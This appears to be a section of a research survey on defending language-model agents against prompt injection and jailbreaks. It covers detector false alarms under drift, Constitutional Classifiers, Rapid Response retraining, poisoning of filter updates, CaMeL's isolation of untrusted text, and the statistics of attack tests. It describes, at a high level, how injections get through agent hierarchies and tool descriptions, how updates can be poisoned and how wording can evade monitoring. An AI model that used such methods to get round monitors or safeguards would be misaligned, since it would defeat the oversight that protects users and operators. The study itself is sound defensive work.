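Shire and Kim trained a simple word-frequency classifier and fine-tuned two language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, as detectors. They also tested two released injection detectors, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI, and two more general safety classifiers from Meta.

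| Detector | F1, ordinary test | False alarms, over-defence | Detection, obfuscation | F1, new subjects | False alarms, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 40.9% | 96.5% | 0.951 | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% | 98.8% | 0.889 | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38.3% | 98.7% | 0.960 | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 21.6% | 90.6% | 0.910 | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 97.0% | 0.795 | 100.0% |
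| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 15.2% | 32.4% | 0.190 | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 18.0% | 48.4% | 0.792 | 22.2% |

The three groups differ in training and in how their thresholds were chosen, so comparisons are safest within a group. Even within a group, the ranking changes with the test. DistilBERT comes second on ordinary prompts but last on over-defence and new subjects. It caught only 43.5% of injections on prompts about code, while on legal prompts it caught 99.2% but also flagged 25.4% of the harmless legal prompts. DeBERTa-v3 does best on ordinary prompts and worst on new structure, although the differences on new structure are smaller than the variation between training runs.

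The injection detector DeBERTa-PI flags four in five harmless prompts about security and every harmless prompt in a new format. A developer who compared it with ProtectAI, the other released detector, only on obfuscated attacks would miss these false positives and choose DeBERTa-PI.

Shire and Kim suggest that training on injections causes over-defence, because Meta's general classifiers raised fewer false alarms than their own detectors. The evidence is mixed, since Meta's classifiers also missed more than half of the ordinary injections and so flag fewer prompts overall. The pattern was reversed on the security prompts from public collections, where ProtectAI's injection detector flagged 8.3% and Llama Guard, a general classifier, flagged 23.7%.

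Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem of false alarms on harmless security prompts. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of these prompts an injection score of at least 0.9. None of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained could reach an F1 score of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public security prompts. Adding 419 harmless security prompts to the training data cut DeBERTa-v3's false alarm rate on the specially written prompts from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%.

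These are stress tests, and Shire and Kim warn against reading the results as false alarm rates in use. The rate in use depends on how common such prompts are. DeBERTa-v3 flags 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 31.4% of harmless public prompts about security. If 1% of a company's harmless traffic is about security, the overall false alarm rate is about 1.5%. If the company then offers the same assistant to its software engineers and that share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 4.3%, although neither kind of prompt has changed.

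### Refusals on real traffic

Production data are more reassuring. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. After the team expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds, a version for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations. A version covering all four kinds of weapon had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%.

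In the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds on WildChat and measured refusals in production. With thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the older design refused 0.073% of production queries and a newer single classifier refused 0.038%. A two-stage version, with only its second stage set to 0.1%, refused 0.036%. The final system, which added an activation probe, flagged 0.05% of queries in a trial from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. At that rate, a million requests would produce at most about 500 false alarms, since some of the flagged queries were presumably real attacks.

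The older design's 0.073% also suggests that most of the improvement from 0.38% came from changes other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds and training data.

These figures suggest that false alarms don't always rise once filters are in use. Both WildChat and production traffic consist of real people's chats, which probably explains why the thresholds carried over so well. The filters also cover a narrow subject that few users ask about. Results could differ for users with other interests, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

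A monthly average can't show drift within the month, and comparisons across longer periods mix drift with improvements to the filter. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, CyberScoop quoted the company as saying it had cut false alarms tenfold since it first described them, and by half since May 2025. These figures reflect improvements to the filter, so they don't show how often an unchanged filter would have raised false alarms.

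### Why a fixed threshold stops delivering its false alarm rate

With a fixed threshold, even a small shift in the scores of harmless cases can greatly change the false alarm rate. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve. A threshold that gives 0.1% false alarms lies 3.09 standard deviations above the average. If a change in traffic moves the whole curve up by 0.76 standard deviations, the false alarm rate rises to 1%, ten times the chosen rate. The same shift would raise a 5% rate to 19%, less than four times as much. Operators need strict thresholds when attacks are rare, and these thresholds are especially sensitive to drift.

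The jailbreak detector MTK was not the only one that exceeded its 5% target when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated instructions to real users' prompts. These are the results for a linear activation probe, with the threshold set on each kind of prompt and tested on other prompts from real users:

| Model | False alarms, curated threshold | Detection, curated threshold | False alarms, real-user threshold | Detection, real-user threshold |
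|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

As with MTK, resetting the threshold makes the detector miss many more attacks. This weakens the argument that drift in normal behaviour is harmless because operators can see it and correct it. At a stricter budget of 1%, no detector based on the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

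The curated threshold was based on only 200 prompts, so chance alone could have produced a rate of up to about 9%, but most of the detectors' results exceeded that. The small sample doesn't explain the gap for MTK, because thresholds based on equally small samples of real users' prompts worked better. Thresholds also transferred better between two collections of real users' prompts than from curated instructions to either collection, which fits Anthropic's experience with WildChat.

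*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a similar failure in a guardrail for agents. A stricter threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol, but it cut the number of real failures detected in Luna from 11 of 19 to one. When the wording of the requests and the format of the source material changed, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of Luna's harmless replies and 35.9% of Sol's. The wording and format changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the false alarms.

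The effect of changes in normal behaviour varies between tests. False alarms rose sharply when Fomin held out the Enron emails, but only slightly for OpenEvoShield over 100 rounds of drift.

### Sources of normal drift in agents

Detectors face more kinds of change with agents than with chatbots. New tools bring new formats. In *PIDS-Bench*, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 71.9% of harmless security prompts wrapped in JSON, a common format for tool outputs. New tasks change the mix of requests, as with the software engineers above, and may also make previously suspicious actions routine.

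Longer inputs can break a detector even when the content is familiar. For their tests on long inputs, Kramár and colleagues padded harmless coding requests with whole code repositories, to an average of more than 900,000 tokens, and hid harmful requests in similar material. The results depended on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
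|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest scores (20 heads) | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens dilutes an attack. If 1,000 harmful tokens sit among 900,000, they make up about 0.1% of a simple average and barely change the result. Using the highest token score avoids dilution, but longer harmless text then has more chances to cross the threshold by accident. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the false alarm rate would be 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but the false alarm rate still rises with length.

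The averaging probes coped poorly with long inputs, but an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought they coped well. A probe that took the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens solved most of the problem, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further tests. Training on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Model updates also cause drift, especially for probes, because the same activations may mean something different in a new model. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. A monitor that reads text can run unchanged after an update, but the new model may phrase its answers differently or call tools in a different order. The gap between Luna and Sol suggests that the same procedure for setting thresholds can give very different false alarm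 rates on two models.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the false alarm rate of an unchanged defence on dated, harmless traffic over many months. A company could collect this by running a frozen copy of its detector in the background, with the original threshold, while it keeps updating the live version. Attacks are so rare that the share of traffic flagged is a good upper limit on the false alarm rate, and analysts would need to label only a sample of the flagged cases. The company could publish weekly rates without publishing anyone's messages.

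The company should publish the weekly figures with the dates of new tools, model updates and product launches, and with separate rates for chat, coding and other uses. It should also run the frozen detector on new attacks each month, so that readers can compare the two kinds of drift on the same system. With 100,000 harmless requests a week, a 0.1% false alarm rate means about 100 false alarms, give or take 10, so a doubling would be obvious. With 1,000 requests, the expected number is one, so the weekly rate would be mostly noise.

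Outsiders could try a smaller version with WildChat, whose conversations are dated, though chats can't show how agents' behaviour changes. If a frozen detector's false alarm rate stayed within a factor of two for a year, tests that vary only the attacks would overlook little that matters. If the rate rose tenfold after a product launch while detection fell by four points, those tests would miss the more serious problem for any operator in the first example's position who would rather miss one attack than handle 2,300 false alarms.

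## Whether updating or redesigning the defence solves the problem

Most tests measure a defence at one point in time, but a company can repair a filter after an attack gets through. If repairs are quick, the speed of recovery may matter more than the test score. If repairs are slow, or stop only the exact attack that prompted them, a good score will mislead people for longer. Updating may even leave the defence worse than before if attackers can tamper with the repair.

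Suppose that attackers discover a new method and make $\lambda$ attempts a day with it. A share $p$ of the attempts succeed until the company repairs the defence on day $T$, and a share $q$ succeed after that. Over $H$ days, the number of successful attacks is

$$N = \lambda\,[\,pT + q(H-T)\,]$$

Here are two invented filters, with 100 attempts a day for 90 days and 80% of attempts succeeding before the repair:

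| | Slow repair | Quick repair |
|---|---|---|
| Days until repair | 30 | 2 |
| Attacks that succeed after repair | 2% | 5% |
| Successes before repair | 2,400 | 160 |
| Successes after repair | 120 | 440 |
| Total | 2,520 | 600 |

The filter with the slow repair would score better on a benchmark of known attacks, although it lets through four times as many attacks over the whole period. But if a single successful attack could be catastrophic, the quickly repaired filter is also inadequate, because about 80 attacks get past it on the first day. Repair time also includes the time the company takes to notice the attack, which faster retraining can't shorten.

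### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave this view its first clear statement for language models. They doubted that anyone could build a filter that resists every jailbreak, and proposed blocking whole classes of jailbreak soon after the first few examples appear:

1. Collect one or more examples of a jailbreak that got through.
2. Have a language model write variants in the same style, each with a different harmful request.
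3. Retrain the filter on the variants, together with harmless prompts.
4. Measure how often new attacks succeed.

They tested this with six jailbreak methods against three chat models protected by Llama Guard 2. One set of test attacks used the same methods with new requests, and another used altered methods, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. After the filter was trained on variants of one example per method, attack success fell more than 240-fold on the first set and more than 15-fold on the second. Much of this reduction depended on the variants. Without them, an average of about 12% of attacks across both sets still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the language model made 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each method.

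These results are for 2024 models, and the test conditions favoured the defence. Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker responded to the retrained filter. Refusals of harmless prompts rose very little, but this part of the test was closed-world because the harmless prompts in training and testing both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues concede that the shared source may partly explain the result.

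The study also measured recovery by the number of examples a filter needs, not by the time it takes. A filter that needs only one example of a new jailbreak will still recover slowly if nobody finds that example for a month. Peng and colleagues accept that their approach depends on promptly noticing new jailbreaks and updating the defence, and on each failure doing little harm. They also assume that the company can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it.

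*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which the company described in May 2025. Other researchers have looked for ways to update defences without waiting for people to label examples, such as the self-labelling that kept a detector current on the jailbreaks of 2023.

Published recovery times are hard to compare because AdaptiveGuard counted updates and OpenEvoShield counted rounds of a simulation. A more useful measure would be the time from a new attack's first success until the attack success rate falls below a stated limit, with no rise in false alarms. The tester should measure that rate on variants that attackers wrote after the repair, since a repair that stops only the original wording hardly counts as recovery.

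### Repetition and coverage

A company can generate its own training examples by running an automated attack tool on its agent, keeping every attack that works, and training the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the tool that found more attacks produced the less robust agent.

They compared two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn to write prompt injections by trial and error. On 560 practice tasks with the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked the agent in 69% of tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the agent on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had trained on. Under whichever attack worked best against each copy, the one trained on PISmith's larger collection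 was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other in 11.

They repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the agent imitates what it does when no injection is present. The last column is for attacks from PIPETTE, their own tool:

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
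| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trial and error | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four set-ups. He et al. think both tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by using that trick on task after task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

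If attackers used ten techniques equally often, training on 7,000 attacks that use two of the techniques would prepare the agent for a fifth of the attacks it meets, while training on 4,000 attacks that use five would prepare it for half. *AutoPI* makes the same distinction in testing by reporting the number of distinct techniques that work as well as the attack success rate, because the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

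He et al. measured coverage by having a language model describe the technique behind each working attack and reducing the descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a family of unseen attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE gives its attack tool an extra reward for working attacks that the current list doesn't explain, and its score reached about 0.6.

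The evidence that repetition weakened the agents is only suggestive. Zorz calls the test small and tough, since the team chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The gap between 19 and 11 is about 1.9 standard errors, and the other gaps between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two tasks. In the set-up with the largest gap, the more secure agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (55% against 61%), so part of its advantage may come from giving up more often. PIPETTE also had the largest collections, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so its good results could be due to coverage or quantity. Training on equal-sized samples from all three tools would separate the two effects. Nobody has checked the coverage ratings against human judgement.

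The full PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. He and colleagues tested it with two automated searches that could make about 250 attempts per task. These are the results for the more successful search, on the same 40 tasks:

| Model | Attack success, original model | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
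| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

None of these agents lost more than about one percentage point on ordinary tasks. However, the search relied on a small attacking model and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. Its attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded only 12.5% of the time, compared with 96% for those of Nasr and colleagues. The models and tasks differed, but a search that rarely broke Meta SecAlign is a weak test of its successor. The team also ran only one round of attack and repair, which can't expose weaknesses that the repair created.

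### Forgetting and poisoning

An updated defence may forget old attacks. If a monitor keeps a running average of normal behaviour, as OpenEvoShield does, and moves it 5% of the way towards each new case, a case loses half of its influence after about 14 updates and 99% after 90. A filter retrained mainly on recent attacks may also forget older ones, and attackers can then return to a jailbreak that it used to stop. He and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their attack tool by keeping every earlier technique on its list, because otherwise the tool could have earned its reward again by reusing old ones. Peng and colleagues trained on all their jailbreak methods together, so their results don't show whether a filter that learns one method after another forgets the earlier ones. A company can easily check for forgetting by rerunning its archive of old attacks after every update.

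An attacker can also poison the updates deliberately. If the attacker plants the same data in every update, the average covers a share $1-0.95^n$ of the distance to the attacker's point after $n$ updates, which is just over half after 14 updates and 90% after 45. A lower update rate slows the attacker, but it equally slows adaptation to legitimate changes. Many-round tests expose this conflict between fast and slow updating.

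This calculation assumes that the monitor learns from every case. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a stricter detector, which accepts and learns from only cases within a fixed radius of its centre. The attacker can't plant the target point directly and has to shift the centre in small steps by planting cases just inside the boundary. With an update rate of 5%, which corresponds to a memory of 20 cases, each planted case shifts the centre by 5% of the radius.

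They compared this with a detector that averages every case it has ever accepted. For that detector, the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ planted cases to shift the centre by $D$ radii, where $n$ is the number of cases it started with. These are the numbers if both detectors start with 20 cases:

| Shift the attacker needs | Planted cases, 5% update rate | Planted cases, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
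| 1 radius | 20 | at least 35 |
| 3 radii | 60 | at least 382 |
| 5 radii | 100 | at least 2,949 |

A detector with unlimited memory is very hard to shift far and doesn't forget, but it gradually stops adapting. After 2,000 ordinary cases, it would need another 2,000 of a new kind to move halfway towards them, while the detector with a 5% rate would need 14.

Kloft and Laskov found a better protection in limiting the attacker's share of the data. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the cases, the expected shift never exceeds

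$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05 radii, and a shift of one whole radius takes half of the data. The limit rises only slightly, to 0.06, in a more realistic model in which the detector may also reject honest cases, provided that the operator restores a safe version and stops updating once false alarms exceed 1%.

Both limits depend on conditions that a deployed AI system may not meet. Kloft and Laskov assume that the centre of honest data stays fixed, so the limits don't cover a period in which normal behaviour is drifting too. New tools can also raise false alarms, and the safety rule would then stop the detector from learning when it needed to. If a monitor keeps a separate average for each agent, a compromised agent supplies all the data for its own average, so limiting its share of the total gives no protection.

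The theory also applies only to this simple kind of detector. An attacker with 1% of the data could shift a running average by about 1% of its radius. But Huang and colleagues found that corrupting 1% of the data in a Rapid Response update could make a fine-tuned filter flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of a set of harmful ones. They conclude that a company can't have fast updates, good generalisation and resistance to manipulation all at once. They tested particular filters, so this may be too pessimistic as a general rule, but it is a good reason to test the update process as well as the filter.

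### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Another approach is to design a defence that doesn't rely on recognising attacks. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) lets an agent read hostile text but limits what the text can make it do. This works against injections in outside content but not against jailbreaks, which come from the user.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the work:

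1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside content. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text, for example to summarise them. It can't call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy, such as sending private data to a stranger.

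Suppose a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and one application contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The instruction may distort the summary, but however it is worded, it can't add an email step, because the planning model finished the program without reading it. Nasr and colleagues therefore left such designs out of their search for adaptive attacks.

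The protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2 and gave it a similar task, with the malicious instruction hidden in a database. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the injection and added the email step. Each agent followed its own rules, but untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

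Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, separates each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data. The interpreter forbids the instruction to depend on the output of any tool, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the data. They measured security with 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, and task costs on 112 industrial maintenance tasks:

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
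|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Fall in tasks completed, average of five models | – | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Fall in tasks completed, two strongest models | – | 13.4 points | about 14 points |

The 0.0% is weak evidence by itself, because the set of attacks was fixed and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The argument from CaMeL's design is stronger, provided that the interpreter enforces the rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can miss some dependencies between values, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that using Python, even a restricted version, rules out strong guarantees about where information flows. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL without any security policies, so their results don't show how well it stops an attacker from corrupting the details of a step already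 in the program.

The reduction in completed tasks is large, though it was smaller for the strongest models. He and colleagues also ran a single CaMeL agent on the small Qwen3-4B. Ready-made injections succeeded 1.7% of the time against it, 33.3% against the unprotected agent and 0.5% against the PIPETTE agent. Under attack, the CaMeL agent completed 37% of users' tasks and the PIPETTE agent 58%. PIPETTE did better on both measures, but the team didn't run its adaptive searches against CaMeL, whose main advantage is resistance to new wording.

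### Which assumptions fail when tasks and tools change

New tasks can make CaMeL less useful, although new wording doesn't weaken it as it weakens a detector. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most task failures came from fixing the program before the agent had seen any data. An ordinary agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs another tool can call it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planning model anticipated the need. A company whose agents move from routine reports to open-ended investigations should therefore expect more tasks to fail, even if attackers do nothing new.

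The program must also handle each tool's output even though the planning model hasn't seen an example. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. They regard this as a modest, one-time job, which is fair for a fixed set of tools, but someone has to write or update a description whenever a tool is added or its format changes. Some failures were less visible because a subordinate agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the program continued as normal.

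The guarantee for teams covers only a strict hierarchy, in which each agent takes instructions from one superior. It doesn't yet extend to agents that talk as equals, share a memory or leave messages in a common queue. Even within a hierarchy, outside text can influence which of the planned steps an agent takes. If the program pays an invoice when a document marks it as approved, a forged document can trigger the payment without changing the program.

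CaMeL also trusts the descriptions of its tools, because the planning model needs them to write the program. Sakib and colleagues found that a model can be much easier to hijack through a tool's description than through its output. They didn't test CaMeL, but its planning model would treat a malicious description as trusted. An operator who connects an agent to a tool from an outside server therefore has to vet the description first, and again whenever the server changes it.

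## How to read and compare the results

A defence's score means little without a comparison, such as the score of a rival defence or of the same system with no defence. The choice of comparison alone can determine whether the defence looks useful.

### Choosing the comparator

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows this with safety routers, which read each request and send it to whichever of several models they predict will answer most safely. The obvious comparison is with the safest single model in the pool, because an operator could send every request there, but someone first has to work out which model that is. In LLMRouterBench, a large routing benchmark, the testers pick the best single model in hindsight from its results on the test data, while the router has to choose without seeing those results.

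Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of hacking requests and 30% of drug requests, and model B to 30% and 10%. An operator who can compare the models only on hacking requests will choose A. If the test consists of drug requests, A scores 30%, while someone choosing after seeing the test results would pick B and get 10%. A router that scores 25% is five points better than the operator's choice and 15 points worse than the choice made with hindsight. If training and test both contained equal numbers of hacking and drug requests, both models would average 20% and hindsight would give no advantage.

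In general, if $h_{\text{test}}(m)$ is the share of test requests to which model $m$ gives a harmful answer, the advantage of hindsight is

$$h_{\text{test}}(m_{\text{train}}) - \min_m h_{\text{test}}(m) \;\geq\; 0$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the model that did best on the training data. The difference can't be negative, so a comparator picked in hindsight can only make the router look worse.

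Bhatti and Vaddina measured the difference on results from HELM Safety, a public benchmark, for 44 models and 393 harmful requests. They fitted the router on some categories of request and tested it on others. These are the average shares of harmful answers:

| Models in the pool | Safest model, picked in hindsight | Safest model, picked on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
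| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With two models, the router was 3.6 points worse than the hindsight choice but 0.7 points better than the choice an operator could actually have made. With 44 models, there was always one that gave no harmful answers to the test requests, so even a perfect router couldn't have beaten the hindsight choice.

The advantage from hindsight was much smaller when the test resembled the training data. In a companion experiment, Bhatti and Vaddina found an advantage of 0.3 to 3.0 points, depending on the size of the pool, when they split the requests at random, and 4.5 to 11.3 points when they held out whole categories. On AgentDojo, holding out whole suites of tasks raised the advantage from 0.3 or 0.4 points to about 2.8. A comparator that barely affects the result in a closed-world test can therefore reverse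 the conclusion in an open-world one.

The fairer comparison doesn't provide much support for routers either. In 91% of the two-model cases, the router sent every test request to the model the operator would have picked anyway, so the median difference was zero. Nearly all of the router's average gain came from choosing a different single model, rather than from deciding request by request. With random splits, the router beat even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points, so routing may be worthwhile where new requests resemble old ones.

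The size of the advantage from hindsight is uncertain elsewhere. Of seven collections of safety results, only three passed the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance, and on two of those the advantage was below one point for pairs of models. It was zero for LLMRouterBench's own pool of 20 models. On HELM, the advantage for the full pool fell from 11.3 points to 1.2 when they used only one of the two automated judges.

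They recommend choosing the comparator on training data alone, reporting the comparator chosen in hindsight separately, and publishing the result for each request so that readers can redo the comparison. The same advice applies to detectors. A developer who compares a new filter with whichever of ten rivals did best on the test data unfairly favours the rivals, while picking a weak rival unfairly favours the new filter.

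Comparing a defended system with an undefended one can also mislead if the two faced different attacks. In AgentDojo's published results for GPT-4o, the defended runs all used one strong family of attacks, while the undefended runs used fifteen. As a result, one defence appears to raise the attack success rate, to 41.7%. When the comparison is limited to that same family, every defence lowered the rate, and the best one cut it from 47.7% to 6.8%. In tests where the attacks change, the undefended system should also face each new attack.

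### Comparing the right quantity

The scores of two defences may also measure different things. *PIDS-Bench* points out that benchmarks such as HarmBench measure whether an attack succeeds against the whole system, so their scores don't show how much the detector contributed.

The reverse mistake is to measure only a detector's warnings. Agents sometimes remark that text looks like an injection. Bhatti and Vaddina tested attacks hidden in the skill files that agents load, and found that the attacks succeeded in 0.4% of the episodes with such a remark and 63% of those without. The 0.4% figure overstates how well a defence that relied on these remarks would work, because an attacker who knew that the agent was GPT-5.4 could choose a wording that it rarely remarked on, which cut the rate of remarks from about 23% to 3%.

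If a silent agent's task went to a second model, the attack would raise or lower the harm depending on the second model, so the rate of remarks alone couldn't show how well the system was protected.

The usual way to compare detectors fairly is to measure their detection rates at the same false alarm rate. If one filter catches 90% of attacks with 5% false alarms and another catches 80% with 1%, neither is clearly better until the tester adjusts a threshold so that their false alarm rates match. Which false alarm rate the tester chooses also matters. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, some detectors that ranked attacks above harmless inputs reasonably well caught almost nothing under a strict limit on false alarms.

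Matching false alarm rates on the test data raises the problem of hindsight again, because an operator has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives. A tester can fairly either keep one threshold throughout or reset it for each kind of input. *Confidently Wrong* fixes each detector's threshold on a clean benchmark, keeps it through five changes of input, and gives a confidence interval for every result. Keeping the threshold fixed shows how well the detector would do if the operator didn't intervene. Resetting it shows how well the detector could do if the operator had a sample of the new traffic. A tester who reports only one of these results should at least say which.

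It also helps to report how far below the threshold a detector scored the attacks it missed. *Confidently Wrong* treats a near-zero score for an attack as more dangerous than a score just under the threshold, because the application takes the near-zero score as a confident verdict that the input is safe.

False alarm rates also need a common unit. Liu recommends measuring them on the agent's own tool outputs, because the rate on ordinary prose doesn't predict the rate on tool outputs. Liu also recommends converting them into blocked tasks, since false alarms add up over a long task.

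### Zeros

A result of no successful attacks is easy to over-read. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest true success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is a one-sided limit. Some papers give the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval instead, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and is somewhat higher:

| Attempts, all failed | One-sided limit | Two-sided limit |
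|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 70 | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Bhatti and Vaddina re-examined tests of four policies meant to restrict an agent's actions, such as asking the user for confirmation or blocking network access. No attack succeeded under any of the policies, each tested on the same 130 episodes. After matching these with comparable undefended episodes, they counted only ten as informative, because an attack that would have failed anyway is no evidence for the defence. Reducing $n$ from 130 to ten raises the upper limit on the attack success rate from about 2% or 3% to between 26% and 31%.

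They also doubt that the policies caused the zeros. The released data contain no record of the software blocking an action, and some of the agents' messages mention the policy, so the agents may have declined to carry out the attack. If so, an attacker who found more persuasive wording might succeed.

The limit rises further if the judge misses successful attacks. If it misses a share $\beta$ of them, the measured rate is $1-\beta$ times the true rate. With a judge that misses one success in four, 130 recorded failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, not 2.3%. In the same collection, the model that served as judge also produced some of the episodes. It recorded a success rate of 26.3% for attacks on itself and 57.5% for attacks on the other four models, and Bhatti and Vaddina can't tell whether it was safer or judged its own episodes more leniently.

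As with any fixed set of attacks, none of these limits applies to attacks unlike the ones tried.

### Repeated attempts

Most tests report the success rate for a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt and $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A clean record in testing may therefore give little reassurance. If all 130 attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be 2.3%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts, a tester would need about 5,800 independent failures in a row.

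Real attempts are seldom independent, however, and the formula can be far off in either direction. One reason is that targets differ. These three invented systems all have an average success rate of 1% per attempt:

| How successes are spread | Targets broken within 100 attempts each |
|---|---|
| Every target gives way 1% of the time | 63% |
| One target in ten gives way 10% of the time, the others never | 10% |
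| One target in 100 gives way every time, the others never | 1% |

A target here might be a harmful request or an agent's task. The last system is the safest when the target is chosen at random, but an attacker who will accept any target only needs to find the weak one.

The success rate also depends on how many times the attacker tries. Sending the same prompt 100 times may help if the model chooses its words with some randomness, but it amounts to one attempt if the model always chooses the most likely next word. An attacker who learns from each failure, as the teams in LLMail-Inject did, can do better still, and may raise the success rate from almost zero to nearly 100%.

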